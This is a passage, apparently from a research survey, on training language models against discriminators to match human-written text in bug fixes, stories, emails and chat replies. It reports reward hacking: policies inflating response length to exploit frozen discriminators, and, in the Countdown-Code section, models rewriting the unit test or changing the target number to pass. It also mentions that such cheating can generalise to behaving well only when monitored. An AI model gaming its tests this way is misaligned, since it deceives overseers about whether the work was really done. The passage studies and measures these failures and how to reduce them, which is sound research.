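Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix Python programs that people had submitted to programming competitions. Each of the 22,000 training examples contains the problem, the faulty program, a set of unit tests and a human-written fix. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reasons about the bug and then writes the whole corrected program. VARL multiplies the test result by the score of a discriminator whose input is the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix.

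Programmers usually change as little as possible, so the researchers measured style by the size of the edit. They counted how many tokens one would have to insert or delete to turn the faulty program into the fixed one. The table compares four kinds of training, tested on 500 programs from problems the policy had not trained on.

| Training | Accuracy | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the human fixes | Little gain | Small |
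| Reward from the tests alone | Large gain | Very large |
| Reward from the discriminator alone | No gain | Small |
| VARL | From 50% to 65% | About as small as people's |

The model trained on the tests alone learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite being prompted not to. VARL was about as accurate, and its edits had nearly the same range of sizes as the human fixes.

One test program, for example, had two faults. It stored the result of Python's sort command, which returns nothing, and it used the wrong symbol for raising a number to a power. The SFT model corrected only the symbol. The model trained on the tests alone replaced the program with a new one that gave wrong answers. VARL's model moved the sort command to its own line, corrected the symbol and left the rest unchanged, and its program passed.

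In theory, the discriminator could also have taught correctness. If people's fixes are always correct, a wrong program has a target probability of zero, and the ideal discriminator scores it zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that it did not teach correctness because the small size of the edits is directly visible in the examples, while correctness is only implicit. To reject a wrong fix, the discriminator would have to find the remaining bug, and it started from a model that could repair only about half of these programs. It also had to give its score without reasoning first. RARO's critic, which reasons in words, did learn to recognise correct solutions to Countdown puzzles, but those are much easier to check than programs.

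The gain in accuracy therefore came from the tests, and the human fixes determined the form of the answer. With 500 test programs, the standard error is about 2 points, so a 15-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence about style is narrower, since the researchers measured only one property of style, edit size. A developer who already knows that small edits matter could penalize large ones in the reward, with no discriminator and no human fixes. Damani and colleagues did not compare VARL with this simpler method. The discriminator's advantage over a penalty would be in qualities that nobody thought to measure, such as sensible variable names, which the experiment does not test.

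### Stories

Unit tests can't check stories, so Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged them during training. It compared each generated story with one that a Reddit user had written for the same prompt, and the generated story passed if Gemini preferred it. The targets were 25,000 highly rated Reddit stories. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, had first gone through SFT on the same stories. Gemini also wrote the summaries that the discriminator saw in place of the full stories.

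A stronger model, GPT-5.5, judged the results on 200 new prompts, using different instructions. VARL raised the win rate against the human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's verdict alone did slightly better, but the difference may be due to chance, since a win rate near 22% has a standard error of about 3 points here. Both models still lost most comparisons with the amateur writers.

The two models differed much more in variety. GPT-5.5 labelled 200 stories from each model, and the human ones, on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. From the labels, Damani and colleagues calculated two measures:

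- The entropy of each feature, averaged over the 15. It is zero if every story gets the same label and highest if all the labels are equally common.
- The total variation distance from the human stories, also averaged. For one feature, this is the share of a model's stories that would need a different label to match the human proportions.

Training on Gemini's verdict alone gave the lowest entropy and the greatest distance from the human stories. More than half of that model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, so the distance for tone alone was at least 0.4. GPT-5.5 also labelled about 30% of the model's stories as overwritten, but almost none of the other models' stories. In one, the first human to reach a land of elves stumbles out of a portal "naked as a beast", and the narrator soon knows that the world is doomed.

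VARL's stories were much more varied and closer to the human proportions. The discriminator alone also kept the policy close to the human stories but barely raised the win rate. SFT was the worst at imitating the human stories, even though that is its training objective. It lowered the win rate and moved the model's features further from those of the human stories, probably because of the repetition and incoherence described earlier.

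These measures are limited because the summaries that the discriminator saw cover many of the same features as GPT-5.5's labels, including tone, plot structure and originality. The result therefore shows that VARL matched human stories on roughly the features it was trained to match, not that its stories resemble human ones in other ways. The measures also compare one feature at a time, so a model could write the right share of comedies and of sad endings but put all the sad endings in the comedies.

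### Why a KL penalty did not preserve variety

Damani and colleagues tested a KL penalty as a potentially easier way to keep a policy's writing human-like. They ran SFT on the human stories, then trained on Gemini's verdict with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, using $\beta$ values of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. A stronger penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to the human ones but also limited the gain in win rate. Even with the strongest penalty, the stories were further from the human ones than those from VARL, which used $\beta = 0.001$.

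The researchers attribute this to the penalty working on individual tokens, while style is a property of the whole text. That is probably not the main reason, because the penalty does cover the whole text. The expected token penalties, summed over a story, equal the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole stories.

A likelier reason is that a change in style costs very little. Suppose the SFT model wrote ominous stories 10% of the time, as people did. The smallest KL divergence that raises this share to 50% is

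$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9}\approx 0.51.$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty for this shift is about 0.005, while each win over a human story gives a reward of 1. If an ominous tone made a story even slightly more likely to win, adopting it would increase the expected reward after the penalty. A much larger $\beta$ would prevent the shift but also limit the improvements the developer wants.

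The penalty also pulls the policy toward the SFT model, but SFT had already moved the policy's features away from those of the human stories. A refitted discriminator compares the policy's output with the human stories, so it can lower the reward for an ominous tone once that tone becomes too common.

### Seven texts by one author

A policy trained on bug fixes or Reddit stories from thousands of people learns a blend of their habits. In 2024, Shaikh and colleagues tested whether DITTO could teach a model to write like one person. DITTO ranks that person's texts above everything the model's checkpoints generate. They trained a separate version of Mistral 7B for each of twenty writers, using seven texts per writer. Ten of the writers wrote emails and blog posts, and the other ten wrote news articles.

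GPT-4 again judged the generated texts, comparing them with a real text by the author that had been left out of training. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others.

| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4 with the seven texts in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Mistral without examples | 27.3% | 18.1% |
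| Mistral with the seven texts in its prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| Mistral after SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Mistral after SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| Mistral after DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

DITTO had the highest average in both groups. Its lead was statistically significant in every case except on emails and blog posts against GPT-4 with examples.

SPIN did worse than SFT in both groups. This is one of the few tests of SPIN on human-written targets, and it gives no sign that SPIN works better on them than on model-written ones. But SPIN was designed for thousands of examples, so a test with seven examples is weak evidence of how it would do with a large collection of human writing.

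Most of DITTO's benefit came from the first few texts. In relative terms, its win rate was 5% higher with two texts than with one, about 12% higher with three and about 15% higher with seven. DITTO depends on a model that can already follow instructions. When the researchers used SFT to teach an author's style to a version of Mistral that had only been pre-trained, the resulting model won 10.4% of its comparisons with DITTO. They suspect that a handful of texts is too little to teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like the author.

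### When the author is the judge

Shaikh and colleagues also ran a study in which the people who supplied the examples judged the results. They recruited 16 participants on Twitter, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting language models. Each described four email tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and supplied two example emails for each of two tasks. The participants then compared emails that five systems had written for the other two tasks, without knowing which system wrote which.

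| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| SFT | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the participant's examples | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote and revised | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 27.3% |

Each win rate is based on 128 comparisons, so the standard errors are about 4 points. DITTO's lead over every other system was statistically significant. Participants got slightly worse results from GPT-4 by describing what they wanted than by giving it their four emails, which supports the idea that some qualities of writing are easier to show than to state. Shaikh and colleagues also report that people needed about a tenth as many examples as pairwise preferences to get similar results.

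However, people wrote only part of these targets. The participants could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they typically changed a little under half of it. DITTO may therefore have learned mainly what people remove from GPT-4's writing. GPT-4's emails in the study contained more stock phrases, such as "hope this message finds you well", than DITTO's.

### Replies that pass for a particular user

DITTO needs a new training run for every author. Wang and colleagues instead trained one model to imitate many people by giving it each person's earlier messages and a short summary of their habits. They used chatbot conversations from 1,288 people and Reddit discussions involving 1,282, and tested the model on people who were not in the training data.

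The reward was the rating from the prompted judge described earlier, Qwen3.5-397B, which stayed the same throughout training. Its very long instructions told it to assess what each reply responds to, what the person was trying to do, and whether the style fits, and to deduct points for signs of a chatbot, such as numbered action plans, generic reassurance and too many dashes. The researchers had written down many of the differences that a trained discriminator would have to learn from the examples.

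They compared this "Turing reward" with two other rewards, starting from the same SFT model and using the same data. A similarity reward measured how much of the real reply's content the generated reply covered. A likelihood reward measured how probable the real reply became after the model wrote out its reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged replies from models trained with the Turing reward to be the most human in both chat and Reddit discussions. The similarity reward hardly improved on SFT. The likelihood reward did worse than the other two, so the researchers left it out of their test with human participants.

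The people's judgments were less clear-cut. They picked replies from the model trained with the similarity reward over real ones 50% of the time in chat and 52% on Reddit, compared with 57% and 50% for the Turing reward. The Turing reward had a clear lead in chat, but the difference on Reddit could easily be due to chance. On Reddit, both rewards made replies harder to tell from real ones than SFT alone did.

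In chat, people already could not tell the SFT model's replies from real ones. They would pick a perfect imitation over the real reply 50% of the time. They picked replies from the model trained with the Turing reward more often than that (95% confidence interval 52% to 62%), which means that these replies fit their idea of the user better than the user's own replies did.

The design of the reward makes this kind of overshoot likely. The formula is

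$$r = \frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6},$$

where $s$ is the judge's rating from 1 to 7. A rating of 4, which means that the judge cannot tell the replies apart, earns 0.5. A rating of 5, which means that the generated reply looks more likely to be the real one, earns 0.67. The cap removes the incentive to go beyond 5, but the policy still earns more by seeming more human than the real person. A refitted discriminator would correct this overshoot, as in the museum example.

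Real people also do things that a judge may find implausible. In one chat example, the user changed the subject, while every model stayed on the previous topic.

### Style without content

A reply can sound like a person without containing what the person would have said. The Turing reward and the similarity reward produced about the same overlap in content with the real replies, although only the similarity reward measured it. The overlap was tiny, averaging 4.7% in chat and 3.3% on Reddit in one set of runs with the Turing reward. Low overlap is partly unavoidable, because the same person could say many different things at the same point in a conversation.

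When Wang and colleagues gave the policy only a summary of the user's habits, without the user's earlier messages, its replies seemed about as human as before, but on Reddit they were less specific to the user and the conversation. A few notes about tone, length and punctuation seem to be enough to make the replies sound human.

The chat model's style also carried over to conversations in which users ask an assistant to complete tasks. Without further training, its replies averaged 3.86 out of 7 for human-likeness, compared with 3.65 for the similarity reward and 3.27 for SFT. The overlap in content was 32%, 31% and 18%, respectively. Requests in such conversations are more predictable, which may be why the overlap was much higher than in open-ended chat.

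Developers could use such imitations to train assistants by having a model play the user. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They refined the simulated users' instructions against real conversations instead of training a policy to play the user. A 4-billion-parameter coding assistant trained on conversations with these simulated users averaged 34.0 over three benchmarks, compared with 32.0 when the simulated users had generic instructions. On the most realistic benchmark, it reliably solved 16.5% of tasks instead of 12.8%, a difference of only four tasks out of 109. A more human-like simulated user may therefore help, but the gain is small and uncertain.

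### A prompted judge and a trained one

A language model that is only prompted to judge can fail badly as a reward. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted a companion chatbot that talks like a person. They first found that leading language models could not reliably tell whether a person or a machine had written a given sentence. When they used such a judge as the reward anyway, the reward kept rising while the policy's replies became strange.

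They then trained their own judge, a discriminator in the strict sense. They had pairs of people chat with each other over four or five days to produce the human examples, and used language models to produce the machine examples. The judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the policy gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is "human" and 0 if it is "machine".

When Zhang and colleagues trained the judge only on isolated replies, it learned to rely on style, and the policy learned to write replies that sounded human but did not fit the conversation. They therefore added two kinds of example. In one, they replaced the last reply in a human conversation with a model's reply. In the other, they swapped the final user messages of two conversations, so that neither reply fit what came before it. Both were meant to train the judge to assess whether a reply made sense in context.

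The resulting 32-billion-parameter chatbot did much better than the model it started from. But Zhang and colleagues also trained it on a reward for empathy, so the improvement does not show how much the discriminator contributed.

Several differences might explain why a prompted judge worked for Wang and colleagues but not here. They gave their judge the real reply alongside the generated one, as well as the person's earlier messages, and comparing two replies is easier than classifying one sentence. They also gave it far more detailed instructions. Finally, they limited two obvious ways of exploiting the judge by capping the rating and penalising replies much longer or shorter than the real one.

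### How reliable the judges are

Only the bug-fixing results rest entirely on automatic measurements: whether the code passed its tests and how many tokens changed. Language models judged the stories, the twenty authors' styles and most of the comparisons between user simulators. GPT-5 was the only judge in the poetry experiment by Cai and colleagues, the other experiment with human-written targets.

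Model judges can favour text like their own. Shaikh and colleagues noticed this in newer versions of GPT-4, so they used an older one. The bias probably did not matter much here, since DITTO beat GPT-4's own writing, and participants in the user study also ranked DITTO first and SFT second.

People are not always better judges than a language model. Wang and colleagues compared their participants' majority votes with Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts for 50 chat users and 50 Reddit users. Claude identified the real reply at least as often as the participants did in most cases, and the two did about equally well on chat replies from models trained with the Turing reward. The participants did not know the users and had to form an impression of each one from over 1,000 words of earlier messages. Each judgment took them about 40% more time on Reddit, where the messages were longer.

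Participants in the DITTO study knew their own style, so their judgments are the most direct human evidence that a model can learn how someone writes. VARL has had no comparable test. Its stories and bug fixes are human-like as measured by GPT-5.5's labels and the size of the edits, but Damani and colleagues did not ask programmers whether they would accept the fixes or readers whether the stories seemed to be written by a person.

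## Ablation studies of unstable and exploited discriminators

Researchers tried to train text models against discriminators for years before PARED, GAD and VARL, mostly without lasting success. Ablation studies, which change or remove one part of a method at a time, help explain why the newer methods work better and how they can still fail.

### Text GANs from 2016 to 2019

In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used a discriminator's score as a policy-gradient reward for text. They first trained a small recurrent network on the target text, as in SFT, then alternated between updating this policy and refitting the discriminator. The discriminator could score only finished texts, so they estimated the value of each token by completing the text several times from that point and averaging the scores.

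In the SeqGAN paper's main test, a network with random parameters generated 10,000 target sequences and then assigned probabilities to the policy's output. The average negative log-probability, where lower is better, was 9.04 after likelihood training and 8.74 with SeqGAN. In another test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether a person had written each of 60 poems. They said yes 54% of the time for SeqGAN's poems, 42% for the likelihood-trained model's and 60% for the real ones.

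Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, pointed out that a policy can score very well on the first measure by repeating one probable sequence. A developer can get a similar effect without a discriminator by lowering the sampling temperature $\alpha$, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/\alpha$ and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.4, a likelihood-trained model scored 5.50, better than SeqGAN and three later GANs, which scored between 6.91 and 8.25. The apparent gains in quality could therefore have come from a loss of variety.

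To compare GANs fairly with likelihood training, Caccia and colleagues measured quality and diversity at many temperatures. They built a GAN with improvements from several papers and tried 300 combinations of settings for it, but only about 50 for likelihood training. Likelihood training still gave better quality at every level of diversity. The GAN's output became much less varied as soon as adversarial training began, and most of the official GAN code they tried was prone to extreme mode collapse, where the policy writes only a narrow range of texts. The best GANs had small learning rates and a lot of likelihood training beforehand, so they probably did well because adversarial training changed them little. The researchers concluded that adversarial training caused more trouble than the compounding errors it was supposed to fix.

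*Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) also ranked likelihood training first. In *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), ScratchGAN narrowed the gap without any likelihood training, using very large batches, a reward for every token and a regularised discriminator. One measure slightly favoured ScratchGAN, while another suggested that the likelihood-trained model's texts were more diverse. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) describes text GANs as extremely sensitive to their random starting parameters and settings, and notes that the discriminator's signal can be too weak to teach fluent language.

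### What has changed since

Pretrained policies already write fluently, so they no longer have to learn the language from the discriminator's reward. In GAD and VARL, the discriminator also starts as a copy of a language model, with a small added layer that produces the score.

KL penalties are probably not the main reason newer methods improve on SeqGAN. Many of these methods add a KL penalty, which SeqGAN lacked, but the penalties are weak, and Damani and colleagues used none for bug fixing.

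Newer methods also score responses relative to a group, so that below-average ones lose probability. SeqGAN weighted each update by $D$, which is always positive, so it raised the probability of every sampled text. Caccia and colleagues' GAN had a learned baseline with a similar purpose and still performed worse than likelihood training, so pretraining is the most likely reason for the difference.

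The objection about temperature still applies to some newer results. Chi and colleagues sampled from all their models at temperature 0.8 and did not test SFT at a lower one, so part of GAD's lead could come from reduced variety. Wiliński and colleagues, however, evaluated PARED at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, so training that only concentrated probability on the tokens that were already most likely would not have changed its answers.

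### Freezing the discriminator in PARED

Wiliński and colleagues tested whether the discriminator needs to be updated as the policy changes. They fitted PARED's discriminator to the starting policy's responses, then either froze it or refitted it during training. The table gives win rates against the unmodified Qwen model.

| Features | Starting model | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | After SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
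| All eight | Unmodified | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Without length | After SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Without length | Unmodified | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Training on the frozen eight-feature reward after SFT made the model much worse than SFT alone, which had reached 79.0%. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the targets averaged 532. With refitting, the average rose only from 553 to 648.

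The discriminator's coefficients show why longer responses raised the reward. For the adult audience, lengthening a response from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the log-odds through the length and squared-length terms. Ignoring interactions with the other features, that would raise $D$ from 0.5 to 0.91 and the reward, $\log D$, by 0.6. Because the KL penalty had a weight of 0.01, this gain would offset the penalty for a KL divergence of 60 from the SFT model, over 30 times the maximum that choosing the best of 16 drafts can produce.

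The researchers also tracked the discriminator's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random target response scores higher than a random policy response, counting ties as half. In the museum example, a discriminator fitted to the starting policy has an AUC of 0.605. If the discriminator stays frozen and the policy comes to match the target, the AUC falls to 0.5. If the policy goes on to answer "No, try Tuesday." every time, as the frozen reward encourages, the AUC drops to 0.1, because no target response scores higher and only a fifth tie.

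PARED's frozen discriminator ended with an AUC of 0.076 on held-out text. It scored the policy's response above the target about 92% of the time, even though the policy's responses were nearly three times as long. An AUC far below 0.5 clearly indicates that the policy has learned to produce something the discriminator overrates. With refitting, the AUC stayed near 0.54.

Response length did not grow uncontrollably when training started from the unmodified model, possibly because its responses differed more from the targets and so gave the discriminator more to learn from. The discriminator's initial AUC was 0.83 on the unmodified model's responses but only 0.52 on the SFT model's, which were already close to the targets. A 44-term regression fitted to two nearly identical sets of responses may mostly pick up chance differences, which a frozen reward then keeps reinforcing.

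Removing length from the features nearly eliminated the difference between frozen and refitted discriminators. A developer who knows which feature the policy will exploit can therefore get most of the benefit of refitting by leaving that feature out. Refitting matters more when the developer doesn't know which feature the policy will exploit, or wants the policy to match human-written responses on that feature.

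### Freezing the discriminator in GAD

The same failure occurs with a discriminator that reads the whole response. For comparison with GAD, Chi and colleagues trained a student with SFT for one epoch, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs. They then used this discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student began to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the average length of the teacher's.

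When they trained the discriminator alongside the student, they saw no such growth over the whole run of about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up. Refitting the discriminator prevented the extreme failure, although GAD's students still wrote longer answers than the teacher.

The fixed discriminator probably failed because it had never been trained on the very long answers that the student later learned to write. Too little training on the student's early answers was probably not the cause, since the discriminator was trained for two full epochs.

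### Raw stories and summaries in VARL

Refitting a discriminator does not always stop it from using length as a shortcut. Damani and colleagues refitted VARL's discriminator both when it received full stories and when it received only summaries. With full stories, it relied on length, which made the length of the policy's stories swing widely. The stories also won fewer comparisons with human ones during training. With summaries, training was steadier and the policy earned more reward from the judge.

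Such swings can occur when the discriminator lags behind the policy. Suppose human stories average 500 words and the policy's average 700. The discriminator learns that long stories come from the policy, so the policy writes shorter ones. If the policy's average falls to 400 words before the discriminator adjusts, the discriminator must then learn that short stories come from the policy, and the policy starts lengthening its stories again.

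VARL makes this worse by multiplying rewards. If the discriminator can recognise every generated story by its length, it gives them all scores near zero. A story that passes the judge then gets hardly more reward than one that fails, so the policy also stops learning what the judge prefers.

A summary removes most of the information about length. This makes the discriminator's task harder, but the remaining differences are closer to what the developer wants the policy to learn. The feature map may also matter more than replay buffers and the other stabilising techniques, since the full-story runs apparently used the same ones as the summary runs.

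### Too strong or too weak

A discriminator can be too accurate to provide a useful reward. If four responses get $D$ values of 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, their weights after subtracting the average are at most 0.002, and the policy hardly changes. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the size of the weights but also magnifies any errors in the differences between $D$ values. The signs of this failure are an AUC or accuracy near 1 on new responses, rewards near zero and no progress on the task.

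Chi and colleagues tested GAD with a discriminator larger than the policy, which is one way to make the discriminator stronger. A 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered a 3-billion-parameter policy's score on the main test from 48.9 to 47.8, and a 14-billion-parameter one lowered a 7-billion-parameter policy's score from 50.8 to 50.5. The second difference is too small to mean much, but the larger discriminator did not help in either case.

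A discriminator that is too weak gives high scores to the wrong responses. Yu and colleagues saw this when they updated the policy many times between discriminator updates. The policy improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Training was stable when they refitted the discriminator on the policy's new output after each policy update.

The reward keeps rising during this failure, so a developer has to detect it with another measure, such as response length, distance from the targets' features or a separate judge's verdict. An AUC below 0.5 is also a sign, as in PARED.

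An AUC near 0.5 is harder to interpret because the policy may match the targets, or the discriminator may be unable to detect the remaining differences. In the refitted PARED run after SFT, the AUC ended at 0.54, while a broader measure of distance between the policy's features and the targets' roughly tripled. To tell the two cases apart, a developer could train a new, more flexible discriminator on the final responses and check whether it does better than chance.

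### How the stabilising techniques work

**Warm-up.** A discriminator's scoring layer starts untrained, so its first scores are close to arbitrary. Damani and colleagues train only the discriminator for the first 20 steps. Chi and colleagues train it throughout the epoch of SFT. When they instead started adversarial training with an untrained discriminator, the 7-billion-parameter student's score on the main test fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below SFT alone.

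**Balanced batches.** VARL trains its discriminator on only one of the eight responses to each prompt. Training on all eight would let it reach 89% accuracy by labelling everything "policy".

**Training only on correct responses.** Suppose half of a policy's bug fixes fail their tests and all the human fixes pass. A discriminator could then reach 75% accuracy just by detecting failures. That would teach the policy nothing new, because failed fixes already get a reward of zero from the tests. Damani and colleagues leave out the failures, so the discriminator has to learn how the policy's correct programs differ from human ones.

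**Replay buffers.** A discriminator trained only on the latest responses can lose its ability to detect older flaws, and the policy can then start producing them again. VARL draws half of the policy responses in each batch from recent ones and half at random from all correct responses so far. Training SPIN against older checkpoints serves a similar purpose.

The buffer introduces an error because the discriminator no longer compares the targets with the current policy alone. If half the model responses it trained on always came from the starting policy, the rewards would become equal only when the average of the old and current policies matched the target. In the museum example, the current policy would have to give the three replies with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, rather than the target probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. VARL's random sample gradually fills with newer responses, which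 reduces this error. PARED keeps half the weight on its initial data throughout, so its error would persist, though it should be small when SFT has already brought the policy close to the targets.

VARL updates the discriminator only when its accuracy on the newest responses is below 80%, which gives the policy time to catch up. If the policy learns to fool the discriminator, accuracy falls and the updates resume.

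Warm-up is the only one of these five techniques directly ablated in the GAD and VARL papers. The reasons for the others are plausible, but Damani and colleagues do not report what happens without each one.

A technique that helps with one reward can hurt with another. Chirra and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, on three small arcade games. They scored play on a scale where random play gets 0 and the expert gets 1. With the GAIL reward, spectral normalisation lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.32. With the bounded reward that their search had found, the average stayed at 0.80.

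### Remaining instability

Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their engineering effort reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it. Chi and colleagues call GAD highly reliable, but they chose the reported checkpoints partly by response length.

Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability from alternating between discriminator and policy updates. PARED has an advantage here because it fits a logistic regression, which has a single best solution that can be found reliably, unlike a large neural network. They limit their claim about refitting to the length shortcut they observed and do not say it prevents every kind of reward hacking. Their main runs used a single random seed, so they cannot show whether PARED avoids the sensitivity to random starting conditions that affected early text GANs.

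## Evidence on whether the trained models are better aligned

An aligned language model does what people want, honestly and without causing harm. A discriminator instead rewards resemblance to the target responses. A reply about removing candle wax can sound like one from a helpful person and still give advice that would damage the tablecloth. Small edits, varied stories and human-sounding emails therefore do not show by themselves that a model is better aligned. The most direct evidence comes from one experiment with a small model and an arithmetic game.

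### Cheating on Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the number game Countdown into a programming task that a model can either solve or cheat at. The model gets two Python files. One contains a few numbers, a target and a blank for the answer. For example, with the numbers 2, 29 and 54 and a target of 56, a correct answer is 54/2 + 29. The other file contains the test that checks the answer. The model has to return both files, so it can rewrite the test to accept anything. Running the returned test gives the training reward. Researchers can also check the answer against the original puzzle to see whether the model really solved it, which they can't do as easily for most real tasks.

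Damani and colleagues used 15,000 of these puzzles for training and 800 for testing. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them contain cheating. The policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, first went through SFT on the demonstrations. The discriminator then received the two returned files but not the policy's reasoning. VARL multiplied the discriminator's score by the result of the returned test, so the policy could tamper with the verifier.

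| Training | Puzzles solved | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | Little gain | Rare |
| SFT, then reward from the returned test | Under 4% | Over 96% |
| SFT, then reward from the discriminator alone | Little gain | Rare |
| VARL | From 20% to 60% | 1% |

The cheating rate is the share of responses that pass the returned test minus the share that pass the original one, so a rate above 96% means that fewer than 4% of responses can have passed the original test. A model trained directly on the original test solved only slightly more puzzles than VARL's model.

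VARL's policy started to cheat around step 30 of training, but the rate of cheating soon fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suspect that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the policy had written the response, which lowered the reward for cheating.

A KL penalty toward the SFT model did not have this effect. Cheating stayed above 96% with no penalty, with $\beta = 0.001$ and with $\beta = 0.01$. As in the story experiment, the penalty was probably too small. If the SFT model cheated 1% of the time, always cheating would mean a KL divergence of about 4.6. At $\beta = 0.01$ that reduces the reward by 0.046, while passing every test instead of a fifth of them raises it by 0.8.

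The choice of model and demonstrations made cheating especially likely. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned models on the returned test without SFT, only two learned to cheat, including Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. SFT on about 15,600 demonstrations, only 1.2% of which showed cheating, was enough to make some of the other models cheat too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a cheating rate above 96%, although Llama 3.1 8B's rate stayed near zero.

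The demonstrations also affected how the models cheated. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained without them, changed the target number in the answer file. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained on demonstrations of o4-mini cheating, rewrote the test almost every time. The cheating model in the VARL experiment also rewrote the test, so it may have learned this from the same demonstrations that the discriminator used to suppress it.

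The check for real solutions could have passed a model that changed the target number, because it runs the returned answer file, which contains the target, against the original test. This would not apply if the researchers restored the original target first. If this were possible, the model trained directly on this check would probably have come close to 100%, and it did not.

A more important limit is that this kind of cheating is easy to detect, because nine tenths of the demonstrations leave the test file unchanged. In the bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator did not learn to reject wrong programs, which can look just like right ones. A discriminator is therefore more likely to stop cheating that looks unusual than cheating that looks like ordinary work.

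We also don't know whether the benefit carries over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on these puzzles also cheated on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. According to *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), earlier research suggests that such cheating can lead to worse behavior, such as behaving well only when monitored. Preventing cheating in training might prevent these problems too, but Damani and colleagues tested VARL's model only on the puzzles.

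### Adding or multiplying the rewards

VARL's result also depends on multiplying the two rewards. Suppose honest attempts solve the puzzle 20% of the time, and the discriminator scores them 0.5 and cheating responses 0.02.

| Combination | Average reward for an honest attempt | Reward for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 1 + 0.02 = 1.02 |
| Product | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 |

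With the sum, cheating gets a higher reward than honest attempts, even though the discriminator detects it almost perfectly. Honest attempts would get the higher reward only if their discriminator score exceeded the score for cheating by more than 0.8. With the product, they get the higher reward when the score for cheating is less than a fifth of theirs.

Damani and colleagues tried both adding and multiplying the discriminator and test rewards. The sum did much worse than the product on Countdown-Code but about as well on bug fixing. The two rewards rarely conflict in bug fixing, because a small edit looks human and can also pass the tests. They conflict on Countdown-Code because the easiest way to pass the test is also the easiest for the discriminator to detect.

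A developer could keep the sum and give the discriminator more weight. This would reduce the incentive to cheat, but it would also increase the reward for wrong answers that look right, and the developer would have to find a suitable weight for each task.

### How many demonstrations can cheat

A discriminator lowers the reward for cheating only when the policy cheats more often than the demonstrations do. Its effect on cheating therefore depends heavily on the demonstrations being mostly honest, as a short calculation shows.

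Let $t$ be the share of demonstrations that cheat and $q$ the share of honest attempts that succeed. Suppose that the discriminator is optimal but notices only whether a response cheats. If nearly all of the policy's passing responses cheat, a cheating response earns

$$D^*(\text{cheating}) = \frac{t}{t+1},$$

while a successful honest response earns almost 1, because nearly all such responses come from the demonstrations. An honest attempt therefore earns about $q$ on average, and training moves the policy back toward honesty only if

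$$q > \frac{t}{1+t}, \quad\text{or}\quad t < \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If 10% of the demonstrations contain cheating ($t = 0.1$) and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time ($q = 0.2$), cheating gets a reward of 0.09 and an honest attempt gets 0.2. If more than a quarter of the demonstrations contained cheating, cheating would get the higher reward and the policy would not recover from it. On harder puzzles, where honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, this threshold would fall to about 5% of demonstrations.

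By the same calculation, some cheating should remain. If only 1% of the policy's passing responses cheated, an optimal discriminator would give those responses 0.91 and honest ones 0.48, because cheating would be rarer in the policy's output than in the demonstrations. Once honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, cheating and honest attempts earn the same expected reward when the policy cheats in about 14% of its attempts.

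VARL's policy cheated only 1% of the time, less often than the demonstrations it imitated. One possible reason is that the replay buffer kept some cheating responses from around step 30, so the discriminator could keep associating cheating with the policy after the policy had mostly stopped. Training also has few cheating responses to reinforce when the policy rarely cheats. Damani and colleagues did not vary the share of cheating demonstrations, so it is unclear whether the result would hold with a larger share. They limit their claim to demonstrations that contain desirable behaviour.

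### Truthfulness and harmlessness scores

The evidence on honesty in ordinary conversation is weaker. SPIN raised the model's score by 11 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. That gain is too large to be chance, and another epoch of SFT raised the score by less than a point.

However, the score measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers on a fixed list of true and false ones, not what the model writes without such a list. OpenAI's models also wrote the target responses, so SPIN may have passed on some of those models' training against such falsehoods. DPO on comparisons judged by GPT-4 raised the score about as much, so the gain is not specific to learning from target responses.

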